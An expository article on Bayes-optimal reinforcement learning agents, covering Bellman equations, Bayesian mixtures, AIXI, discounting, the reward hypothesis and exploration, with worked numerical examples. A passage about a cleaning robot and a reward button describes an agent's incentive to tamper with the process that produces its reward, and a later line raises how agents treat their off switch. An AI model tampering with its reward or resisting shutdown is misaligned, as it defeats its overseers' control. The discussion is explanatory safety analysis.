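# Reward-maximising reinforcement learning agents in unknown environments

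## The agent, the environment and the reward sum

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems which learn to act from a numerical signal, the reward. The system that chooses the actions is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can, usually without being told how the environment works or exactly what the reward depends on. One example is a program that learns to play a video game from the score. Another is a language model whose developers first train it to predict text and then train it further by scoring its answers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) credits this combination with significant gains in mathematics and programming.

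Much of the theory concerns an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) points out that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but would still leave open how to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has specified those problems precisely enough to compute an answer. The first step is therefore to define the problem precisely.

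### The interaction loop

In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept. A percept consists of an observation, which can be anything from a camera image to a line of text, and a reward, which is a number.

Hutter describes the agent and the environment as two computers joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each computer also has a work tape that the other cannot read. They exchange only actions and percepts, so the agent must use these to infer anything it learns about the environment.

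So far, the agent and the environment could be swapped without changing the description. The reward breaks this symmetry. Hutter adds it because people will eventually be part of the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

The boundary between agent and environment is a matter of convention. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even if the agent knows a good deal about it. They always place the computation of the reward in the environment, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. This requirement is a stipulation about the model and does not make the hardware that computes the reward tamper-proof.

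### History, policy, return and value

Four more terms are enough to state the goal. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives, for every possible history, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value of a policy is the expected return from following it in a given environment after a given history.

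In symbols, write a for an action and e for a percept, where e consists of an observation o and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history before step t is

h = a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁

A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action after h. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept once the agent has taken action a. Multiplying these together, step by step, gives the probability of any complete course of events: π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂), and so on. The return, in the form that Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use, is

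R = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. The factor (1 − γ) in front keeps R between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to read: if every step pays 0.8 on average, the expected return is 0.8. The value V(π, ν, h) is the average of R over all the futures that π and ν can produce together after h, each weighted by its probability. An optimal policy for ν is one that makes this value as high as any policy can.

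In his 2003 paper, Hutter instead uses a plain sum of rewards from the current step to a fixed last step. In both cases the agent maximises the expected sum, so a policy that occasionally does very badly can still be optimal.

### When the agent knows the environment

In the literature, μ denotes the true environment. If the designers give the agent μ, it has nothing to learn about how the environment works and only has to plan.

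If μ is also deterministic and the agent has a finite life, it could in principle check every course of action and pick the best. Hutter remarks that this unrealistic assumption has "trivialized everything". In practice, there are quickly too many sequences to check, since two possible actions at each of fifty steps already give more than 10¹⁵ sequences. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, avoided most of this checking by observing that a decision-maker needs only a rule for what to do now, rather than the whole sequence in advance, provided that the value of each resulting situation assumes good decisions afterwards.

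One of his examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single delicate digging machine. Sent into Anaconda, the machine digs out a fraction c of the gold there with probability p and comes out intact. Otherwise it digs out nothing and breaks beyond repair. Bonanza works the same way with a fraction d and a probability q. If the mines now hold x and y, the most gold one can expect is

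f(x, y) = the larger of p[cx + f((1 − c)x, y)] and q[dy + f(x, (1 − d)y)]

The function f appears on both sides, and this is the whole trick: today's best choice depends on the immediate gain plus the best that one can do from wherever the choice leads. For the general agent the same idea reads

Q(h, a) = the average, over percepts e drawn from μ, of (1 − γ)r + γV(hae)

where Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and V(hae) is the optimal value of the longer history. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. Equations of this kind carry Bellman's name.

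The problem can still be hard when the environment is known. Sutton and Barto give the example of Rubik's cube, which a person may fail to solve despite knowing exactly how it works. In such cases the difficulty is purely computational.

### When the agent has to learn the environment

If the owner of the digging machine doesn't know p and q, the owner can learn about Anaconda's odds only by sending the machine in, which risks losing it. Planning and learning then become one problem, because the same action collects gold and provides evidence about the odds.

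The usual formal way to handle an unknown environment is to give the agent a collection of candidate environments, each a complete hypothesis ν about how percepts follow from actions, with a weight w(ν) measuring its plausibility. The weights before any experience are called the prior, and Bayes' rule combines them with a history to give the updated weights, called the posterior.

In a simple example, the agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each of two candidates. Each step gives a reward with probability 0.8 under the first candidate and 0.2 under the second. The first step gives a reward. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of that outcome under the candidate, which yields 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and then divides both by their total so that they add up to one. The first candidate's weight is now 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the second step also gives a reward, the products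 are 0.64 and 0.04, and the first candidate's weight rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the third step gives no reward, the weight drops back to exactly 0.8, because in this example a missing reward counts against the first candidate as strongly as a reward counts for it.

The totals used in the division have a meaning of their own. They are the probabilities that the agent, averaging over its candidates, gave to a reward before seeing it: 0.5 at first, then 0.68. This average is the mixture, written ξ:

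ξ(e | h, a) = the sum, over all candidates ν, of w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

and the update of each weight after a new action a and percept e is

w(ν | hae) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

The second formula implies that a candidate with zero initial weight always stays at zero, so an agent can never give any weight to an environment that its designers left out. It also covers the known environment as the special case in which all the prior weight is on μ.

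To choose its actions, the agent replaces μ with ξ in Bellman's equations. Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that Bellman's equation solves the problem when the environment is known, and that when it is unknown, a Bayesian replaces the true distribution with a weighted mixture. The weights in ξ change with every percept, so a plan made using ξ already accounts for what the agent would learn along the way and how it would use that knowledge.

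Suppose the agent has two levers. The safe lever is known to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. The uncertain lever gives the same reward with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent considers both equally likely. The uncertain lever's average is only 0.5, so with one pull left the agent should choose the safe lever. With three pulls left and no discounting, the safe lever is still slightly better. With four, trying the uncertain lever first gives an expected total of 2.45, against 2.40 for the safe lever, because the agent can keep pulling the uncertain lever after a good result and loses little by switching after a bad one. An agent that knew from the start which kind of lever it faced would average 2.8, so ignorance lowers the expected total by 0.35 even when the agent acts optimally on what it knows.

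### The reward is part of what the agent must learn

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter note that the agent has a fixed goal, which is to get as much reward as possible. But they stress that this leaves entirely open what causes reward to be high or low. To do well, the agent has to find this out.

The reward is part of the percept, so every candidate environment ν is a hypothesis about rewards as well as observations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in plain language as a combination of dynamics and a reward function. The dynamics are how the world changes and what the agent sees of it, and the reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens. The agent knows neither, and updates its beliefs about both from the same history.

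The agent receives each reward as a number, while the rule that produced it stays on the environment's private tape. For example, a cleaning robot's owner might press a reward button whenever the floor is clean. One candidate environment gives reward for clean floors, and another gives reward for presses of the button. As long as the owner presses the button exactly when the floor is clean, both predict every reward equally well, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights where the prior put them. Their predictions differ only in situations that have not happened yet, such as one where the robot can reach the button. The designer may have intended the first rule, but nothing in the history favours it over the second. Since some physical process or piece of code has to produce the reward, an agent that maximises it may also have an incentive to interfere with that process. *Reward Tampering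 Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses this problem.

Some theorists do not accept an external reward as the right way to specify a goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the framework to agents that assign a utility to whole histories, partly because a goal that the user can specify directly may be safer. The standard theory and most results about it still assume a reward.

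### Where the ideas came from

The oldest part of this framework comes from medicine. In 1933 William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, asked how to divide patients between two treatments when there is little evidence about either. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, counts this as the first statement of the two-armed bandit problem, which was later named after the slot machine. Thompson's rule was to compute the posterior probability that one treatment beats the other and use that probability to set the share of patients who receive it. The statistician Don Berry, interviewed in *Celebrating 70* (2012), says that Thompson wrote of fixing a "fraction" of patients until more evidence came in, and did not quite say to assign each patient at random with that probability, as the modern version does. The rule saw little use for decades until,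 according to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), the technology industry rediscovered it in the 2000s. An exact solution was hard to find, and Peter Whittle, whom Jacko quotes, recalled that the problem wore out many Allied analysts during the Second World War.

The AIXI agent combines Bellman's work on planning from the 1950s with Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated nearly all induction as the task of continuing a long string of symbols, and proposed prior probabilities that depend on the length of the programs that would print the string. The output of Solomonoff's predictor doesn't affect which symbols come next. In 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, made the predictions depend on the agent's actions and used them for planning.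 AIXI plans with a mixture of all computable environments and gives the simpler ones more weight.

### The order of the work

Specifying such an agent, or judging someone else's design, involves several decisions that come in a fairly natural order. The first is how to state the problem, including whether the agent needs its full history or only a summary of the present situation, and how far ahead rewards should count. The second is a rule for choosing the next action while the environment is still uncertain. The third is the choice of candidate environments and their prior weights, on which the rule's behaviour depends. Exploration comes next, because an agent with sensible candidates can still explore too little to find the good options, or so boldly that it ruins itself. The last is approximation, because no real machine can run the ideal calculation.

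Once the agent is specified, the next step is to predict what it will do, especially to the source of its reward and to its own off switch. Those predictions show which restraints the design needs. Tests on trained models come last, because testers need to know what reward-driven behaviour would look like before they can check for it.

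## Stating the problem: states or full histories, and how far ahead rewards count

In general, the probability of the next percept may depend on the whole history h. Most research on reinforcement learning assumes something much narrower, namely that the latest observation o already contains everything relevant:

ν(e | h, a) = ν(e | o, a)

An environment with this property is a Markov decision process, and researchers call its observations states. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives the example of chess against an opponent who always plays by the same fixed rule. The position on the board determines what can happen next and how likely it is, regardless of the earlier moves.

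The main advantage is that the agent can keep a table with one row per state and learn by counting, because it returns to the same states. If it has pressed a lever forty times in some state and a door opened thirty of those times, it can estimate the probability of the door opening at about 0.75.

Whether an environment is Markov depends partly on what the designer counts as an observation. A single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. Leike points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that most Atari 2600 games become Markov decision processes once the designer combines the last four frames into one observation.

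Bundling a few recent observations is often not enough. At the supermarket, to take another of Leike's examples, a shopper has to remember what is missing at home, because nothing in the shop shows it. A partially observable Markov decision process deals with this by placing a hidden state s behind the observations. After action a the hidden state changes to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives only a percept e drawn from P(e | s′). It keeps track of the hidden state with a belief b, which gives each possible state a probability:

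b′(s′) = P(e | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), divided by the total over all s′

This is Bayes' rule again, with hidden states in place of candidate environments. The belief is Markov, so an agent that knows both sets of probabilities can plan by treating its beliefs as states. But even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs.

The history-based formulation makes neither assumption and works directly with ν(e | h, a). Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), defends this as the right starting point for a general agent. A designer who starts with histories can still simplify later, without first excluding the many interesting environments that a finite Markov decision process rules out. Leike observes that any environment becomes a partially observable process if every history counts as a state, so the formal gap is smaller than it looks. The substantive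 assumption in the usual models is that there are finitely many states.

### A corridor and the digits of π

In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) use a simple maze to isolate the need for memory. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a signal shows whether the goal is to the left or right of the junction at the far end. It walks to the junction and turns. The junction looks the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only the last observation can do no better than guess, and its expected return is 0.5. A policy that uses the history gets 1.

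A partially observable model handles this maze easily. The hidden state is the agent's position and the correct side, and after the signal the agent is certain which side is correct. If the signal were wrong one time in five, the agent's belief in the indicated side would stay at 0.8 all the way down the corridor, and the best policy would find the goal 80% of the time.

The agent therefore needs to remember only one bit, but learning to do this is harder than the size of the signal suggests. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, agents built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, solved the maze even when they had to remember the signal for 1,500 steps. Agents built on an older recurrent network began to fail at 250. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in recurrent networks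 that learn by imitating an expert. With a two-bit signal, six of eight training runs produced enough memory for a corridor of five cells, one did for twenty cells, and none did for forty.

Some environments can't be modelled with a finite set of hidden states. Suppose that at every step the agent guesses the next digit of π, receives a reward of 1 if it is right, and then sees the digit. Suppose also that a model with finitely many states produced these digits with certainty while the agent kept guessing 7. Because there are finitely many states, some state would have to be possible at two different times. With the guess fixed, what follows a state depends only on that state, so the same digits would follow both times. The expansion would then repeat in a cycle from the earlier time onward, which would make π rational, but π is irrational.

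Yet this environment is simple in another sense, because a short program can compute it. In 2003, Hutter used the digits of π as an example of a sequence that an ideal predictor learns to continue after seeing the first few digits. But the program needs more and more working memory as it runs.

### What full histories cost

The optimal value in a Markov decision process satisfies

V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of the average of (1 − γ)r + γV(s′)

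where the average runs over the rewards r and next states s′ that can follow s and a. The history-based Bellman equation given earlier has the same form, with V(hae) in place of V(s′), but it gives much less help. A finite list of states yields a finite list of unknowns, and the next state s′ is always on the list. An algorithm can start from arbitrary guesses and correct them until the two sides agree. In the history version, the right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left, so the equation never leads back to a case the agent has met before. It still defines the best action, but, as Hutter stressed in 2014, it rules out any learning method that counts visits, because "no history ever repeats".

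Merging identical observations would not help much in a rich environment, because the agent would see almost every observation only once. In 2003 Hutter considered an agent that might receive video images, live for at most about 2³² steps, and face some 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept.

Treating each history as a state undermines the standard guarantees. Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, converges to the right values in a finite Markov decision process. Proofs of such convergence typically require the agent to visit every state repeatedly, but an agent that treats each history as a state never visits the same state twice.

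Many proofs also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the strictest version, called ergodicity, every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. Atari games come close to this, since a player who loses starts again. The history-based setting allows traps from which the agent cannot recover, as when a robot drives off a cliff.

A designer can sometimes avoid these drawbacks by compressing histories into a small set of states. For a row of slot machines with fixed odds, the agent only needs to count the wins and losses on each machine. Hutter proved in 2014 that if the compressed process is Markov, its optimal policy is also optimal for the original problem. He also showed that compression can work when the compressed process is not Markov, provided that histories sharing a state have nearly the same optimal values. Finding a good compression for an unknown environment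 is difficult, and Leike wrote in 2016 that the search for a general criterion had so far been unsuccessful.

### Keeping the sum finite

The other half of the problem statement is how far ahead rewards count. If the agent runs forever and every reward counts equally, a policy that earns 1 at every step and one that earns 1 at every tenth step both have an infinite total, so the totals cannot show which is better.

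The simplest remedy is a fixed lifetime. But designers seldom know it in advance, since how long people keep an agent running depends partly on how well it does. The more common remedy is to give the reward at step t a weight γₜ and to choose the weights so that their sum is finite. With Γₜ for the sum of all weights from step t on, the value of a policy after history h is

V(π, ν, h) = the expected value of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …) / Γₜ

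Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Geometric discounting is the special case γₜ = γᵗ, which gives the factors 1 − γ and γ in the equations above. Hutter interprets γ as the agent's probability of surviving each step, so γᵏ is its chance of surviving to collect a reward k steps from now.

One way to avoid choosing weights is to plan for a finite lifetime m and let m grow without limit, but the resulting agent may never get any reward. Hutter gives an example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". Work gives no reward, but after any run of s days of work the agent may take s² days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for 10 and then rest for 100, for a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would give only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the later the agent should stop working, and in the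 limit it works forever and gets no reward. Maximising the long-run average reward has a different defect. Any finite number of wasted steps leaves the average unchanged, so an agent could waste its first million steps and still count as optimal.

### The effective horizon

Discounting never cuts off the future completely, but beyond some point the remaining weight is negligible. The effective horizon is the number of steps that covers all but a small share ε of it. With normalised geometric discounting, the weight that remains after the first H steps is

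(1 − γ)(γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + …) = γᴴ

so H is the smallest whole number for which γᴴ ≤ ε, or ln ε / ln γ rounded up. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 this is 4.605/0.1054 = 43.7, which rounds up to 44 steps. At γ = 0.99 it is 459 steps, and at 0.999 it is 4,603. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everything beyond the horizon changes the value of any policy by at most 0.01.

These numbers determine what the agent will wait for. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.3 at every step, and another gives nothing for twenty steps and 1 at every step after that. The first is worth 0.3 whatever the discount factor. The second is worth γ²⁰, which is 0.12 at γ = 0.9 and 0.82 at γ = 0.99. An agent with the lower factor takes the small steady reward, and one with the higher factor waits for the larger one. Both choose correctly, because the choice of γ is part of the goal. A longer horizon also makes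 information more valuable, as in the earlier example of the two levers, where trying the uncertain lever became worthwhile only with four pulls left.

Long horizons make learning harder. For finite Markov decision processes, the best general bound that Leike could cite in 2016 on the number of clearly suboptimal steps grew with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that cubed term a thousand times larger. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real tasks may be much easier, but experiments show the same tendency. In a second version of their maze, Ni and colleagues moved the signal one step behind the starting point, so the agent had to begin by walking away from the goal, a detour that pays off only at the very end. The transformer agents had handled 1,500 steps when the task tested only memory, but failed at 250 in this version. These were small networks by current standards,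 but the result separates two abilities that a high γ requires, remembering what happened long ago and working out which early action led to a late reward.

Under geometric discounting, an agent looks equally far ahead at every age. If the reward at step t instead has weight 1/t², the next 99t steps hold roughly 99% of the remaining weight, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter finds some appeal in horizons that grow this way and remarks that people of age k rarely seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

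### Whether every goal can be a reward

All of this takes for granted that the designer can express the goal as a sum of rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal can capture everything people mean by "goals and purposes". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between lotteries over histories, and begin with the four classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

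- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, it remains so when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery C.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

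These four are enough to give every history h a utility u(h) whose expected value reproduces the preferences. It is then easy to construct rewards by giving the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them may require remembering everything that has happened.

Practical algorithms usually want a reward that depends only on the latest step, and for this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step x in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(x), which may depend on the step but not on the histories. They prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms exactly when

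u(x followed by h) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h)

for some reward r and some discount γ(x) between 0 and 1. They also provide a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. Wyeth and Hutter caution that results of this sort typically rest on Markov assumptions that do not hold for universal agents.

Some ordinary goals break the fifth axiom. David Abel and colleagues showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that a reward based only on the current state and action cannot express certain tasks. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result in a strong form: in every finite environment of this kind, there is at least one way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such reward can express.

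Suppose a robot should leave a building by one door and return by the other, and the designer attaches one reward to each door on the way out and one to each door on the way back. The totals for the two acceptable trips, north then south and south then north, add up to the same number as the totals for the two unacceptable ones, north twice and south twice. Both acceptable trips therefore cannot score higher than both unacceptable ones. The designer can fix this by including in the state the door the robot used on the way out. The objection is therefore about how much of the history the reward can depend on, and it does not refute the broader hypothesis.

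Goals with constraints are a more serious difficulty, because they can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise fares while keeping expected energy use at or below 10 units per trip. Plan A earns 20 and uses 10 units, while plan B earns 30 but uses 12, so the company must prefer A. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the company's chosen plan and plan C, which earns 10 and uses 8 units. Mixing A with C gives an average of 15 in fares and 9 units of energy. Mixing B with C gives an average of 20 in fares and 10 units, which is within the limit, so the company now prefers B. An agent that maximises the expected sum of a reward cannot reproduce this reversal, whatever the reward is. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives have this structure. An organism has to keep its temperature and salt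 balance within survivable limits, and gains nothing from maximising either.

A defender can reply that the designer could penalise energy use in the reward. That often works well enough in practice, but it changes the goal, because the agent may then exceed the energy limit whenever fares are high enough. Bowling and colleagues do not count such cases as refutations. A designer can use their theorem to identify which axiom a goal violates, but the theorem does not settle whether a sensible goal may violate it.

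Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must reject the idea that some goods are incomparable. In a standard example, a person may be unable to rank two outcomes that trade justice against mercy, yet not regard them as equally good. A reward sum cannot represent this, because it assigns each outcome a number and any two numbers can be compared.

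## Choosing the next action when the environment is uncertain

Once the designer has written the goal as a sum of rewards, the agent still needs a rule for choosing actions in an environment it doesn't know. Suppose the designer has also given it a short list of candidate environments with prior weights. A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected return under its mixture ξ. At each step it does the following:

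1. It updates the weight of every candidate with the latest percept, using Bayes' rule.
2. It averages the candidates' predictions with the new weights, which gives ξ.
3. It expands a tree of possible futures: every action it could take now, every percept that could follow, every action it could take after that, and so on to the last step.
4. It works back from the far end of the tree, averaging wherever a percept comes next and taking the maximum wherever it has a choice of action.
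5. It takes the best first action, receives a real percept and starts again.

If m is the last step and later rewards count in full, the agent chooses the action aₜ with the highest value of

Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ)

where Σ(eₜ) means adding up over all percepts eₜ, and max(aₜ₊₁) means taking the best action aₜ₊₁. In words: take an action, consider everything that might come back, choose the best reply to each possibility, consider everything that might come back from that, and continue to the end. Add up the rewards along each complete course of events and weight the total by the probability that the mixture gives to that course. This is the expectimax formula, named after its alternating expectations and maxima. Hutter obtains it by writing out the Bellman equation for ξ all the way to the last step.

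### A safe action and an untried one

Suppose the agent has two actions and three steps left, with no discounting. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has never tried the other action, which gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The candidate environment in which it gives 1 has a weight of 0.3, and the one in which it gives 0 has a weight of 0.7.

The calculation starts at the last step. If the agent has not tried the uncertain action by then, that action has an expected reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent takes the safe 0.5. If it has tried the action, that single trial has eliminated one of the candidates. A reward of 1 raises the weight of the good candidate from 0.3 to 0.3/0.3 = 1, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0. In the first case the agent repeats the action and gets 1 for certain, and in the second it takes the safe 0.5.

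With two steps left and no trial so far, the options are worth

- safe: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- try: 0.3 × (1 + 1) + 0.7 × (0 + 0.5) = 0.95

so the agent stays with the safe action. With three steps left, they are worth

- safe: 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5
- try: 0.3 × (1 + 2) + 0.7 × (0 + 1.0) = 1.6

and the agent tries the untried action. If it gets 1, it repeats the action twice more. If it gets 0, it goes back to the safe action for good.

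Over m steps, trying first gives an expected total reward of 0.3m + 0.7 × 0.5(m − 1) = 0.65m − 0.35, while staying safe throughout gives 0.5m. Trying is therefore better when m is at least 3. Each step of delay lowers the expected total by 0.15, so if trying is better than staying safe, the agent should try immediately. With geometric discounting and no last step, trying has a normalised value of 0.3 + 0.35γ and staying safe has a value of 0.5, so the agent tries if γ is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

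The agent recalculates at every step, but its plan doesn't change as long as the last step stays fixed. Leike notes that reaching a history doesn't change what the agent had planned to do there. A horizon that moves with the agent can be harmful. If an agent always looks exactly two steps ahead and each time values an untried action at 0.95 and the alternative at 1.0, it will never take the untried action, even if it runs for a million steps.

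### Where the value of information comes from

Nothing in this calculation gives the agent credit for curiosity. Trying costs 0.2 on the first step, because the untried action pays 0.3 on average and the safe one 0.5. On each later step there is a 0.3 chance that the agent will be collecting 1 instead of 0.5, which is worth 0.15. The net advantage is therefore

0.15(m − 1) − 0.2

which is −0.05 for two steps and 0.10 for three. The first term is the value of information. It appears because the agent will choose its later actions after seeing the result of the trial.

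In the formula, the maximum over aₜ₊₁ comes after the sum over eₜ, so the agent can choose a different second action for each first percept. If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to commit to a fixed sequence of actions. Over three steps, trying once and then playing safe twice would be worth 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3, and trying three times would be worth 0.9. Playing safe throughout would be best at 1.5, so the agent gains the extra 0.1 only because it can react to what it perceives.

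Information that cannot change a decision is therefore worth nothing to the agent. If the safe action gave a reward of 1, the agent would never try the other action, however uncertain its reward was. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says more generally that optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only where doing so raises expected future returns, and ignores distracting or irrelevant parts of the environment.

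The agent will sometimes take an action that gives no reward in order to gain information. Suppose it cannot test the untried action directly but can spend one step inspecting it, which gives a reward of 0 and reveals how good the action is. With m steps left, inspecting is worth 0.65(m − 1). With five steps left, that is 2.6, compared with 2.5 for staying safe, so the agent inspects, but with four steps left it stays safe.

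Many practical algorithms add an explicit bonus for actions the agent has rarely taken. With a bonus of 0.3, the agent in the example would value the untried action at 0.6 and the alternative at 0.5, so it would choose the untried action even on the last step, when it could no longer use what it learned. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) remark that early behaviour under such methods is very sensitive to the exact size of the bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus. People use bonuses anyway because they take much less computation.

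### Two shortcuts

Planning with only the most probable candidate saves computation, but it can keep the agent from ever trying a better action. In the example, the untried action gives a reward of 0 under that candidate, so the agent takes the safe action on every step. The safe action gives 0.5 under both candidates, so taking it provides no evidence about which is true, and the weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7. Over a hundred steps the agent collects a total reward of 50, while the Bayes-optimal agent's expected total is 64.65.

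Another shortcut keeps the whole mixture but ignores that the weights will change. This agent values the untried action at its present average of 0.3 on every future step, so it compares 0.3m with 0.5m and also never tries the action. It wrongly treats repeated trials as independent. Under the true mixture, the probability of two rewards in a row from the untried action is 0.3, because the first reward would show that the action always gives a reward. This agent would calculate the probability as 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

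The shortcuts can also choose different actions. Suppose the good candidate has a weight of 0.6 and the safe action gives a reward of 0.7. The agent that acts on the most probable candidate now tries the untried action even with one step left, so it gets an expected reward of 0.6 instead of a certain 0.7.

| How the agent plans | Good candidate 0.3, safe action pays 0.5 | Good candidate 0.6, safe action pays 0.7 |
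|---|---|---|
| With the most probable candidate | Never tries | Always tries |
| With the mixture, weights frozen | Never tries | Never tries |
| With the mixture, weights updating | Tries with 3 or more steps left | Tries with 2 or more steps left |

Control engineers have known both errors for decades. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate them with a controller that has to bring a quantity x to zero. A push of size u changes x by bu, plus some noise, and costs Uu², where U is a fixed price on effort. The controller doesn't know b, but has an estimate b̂ with variance σ². Acting on the estimate alone means pushing by

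u = −b̂x / (U + b̂²)

and minimising the expected cost of the next step, with the uncertainty included, means pushing by

u = −b̂x / (U + b̂² + σ²)

With x, b̂, U and the noise variance all equal to 1 and σ² = 98, the best-guess controller pushes by −0.5 and the cautious one by −0.01. The noise almost hides the effect of such a small push, so σ² only falls from 98 to about 97. The cautious controller remains nearly as uncertain and nearly as inactive as before, which engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. The best-guess controller would happen to learn a good deal here, but it ignores its uncertainty and may overshoot badly.

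The cautious formula is exactly right when only one step remains, just as the agent with frozen weights is right on the last step of the safe-or-untried example. Deliberate probing helps only when at least two steps remain. In the two-step problem that Klenske and Hennig solve numerically, the best first push is positive or negative, but never zero, because the controller can learn about b from a nonzero push in time to choose the next one.

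### Bayes-adaptive planning and dual control

The idea of planning for one's own future learning goes back to the 1950s. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) credits Bellman with showing in 1956 that dynamic programming solves the Bayesian bandit problem exactly, though the exact solution usually takes too much computation to be practical. In 1960 and 1961 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed the same idea for machines as dual control, in which the controller has to use the same actions to steer the system and to investigate it. Klenske and Hennig explain that dual control takes account of future observations as well as past ones, whereas ordinary adaptive control considers only past ones.

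In reinforcement learning, the usual form of this idea is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes to Michael Duff (2002). It applies when the environment is a Markov decision process with unknown probabilities. As in a partially observable process, the agent plans with its beliefs as part of the state. It knows how its beliefs will change after each possible percept, and it can calculate how likely each percept is from the mixture. The enlarged process is therefore fully known, and the agent only has to plan in it.

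For the safe-or-untried example, the enlarged process has three states, one for each weight the good candidate can have (0.3, 1 and 0). The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the state unchanged. From state 0.3, the untried action leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and a reward of 1, and to state 0 with probability 0.7 and no reward. In this form, exploration is no longer a separate activity, because trying the untried action is a move that can lead to a state from which the agent can get more reward.

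Most problems have far too many belief states to solve exactly, so Guez and colleagues approximate the plan by simulation. At the start of each simulation, their planner draws one candidate environment at random, according to the current weights, and uses it to generate the percepts. The simulated agent's choices may depend on what has happened in the simulation, but not on which candidate the planner drew. The agent therefore has to learn which environment it is in, and the values averaged over many simulations include the benefit of learning this. Guez and colleagues prove that these values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones, up to a chosen precision, as the number of simulations grows. Thompson sampling also draws a candidate at random, but then acts in the real environment as if that candidate were the true one.

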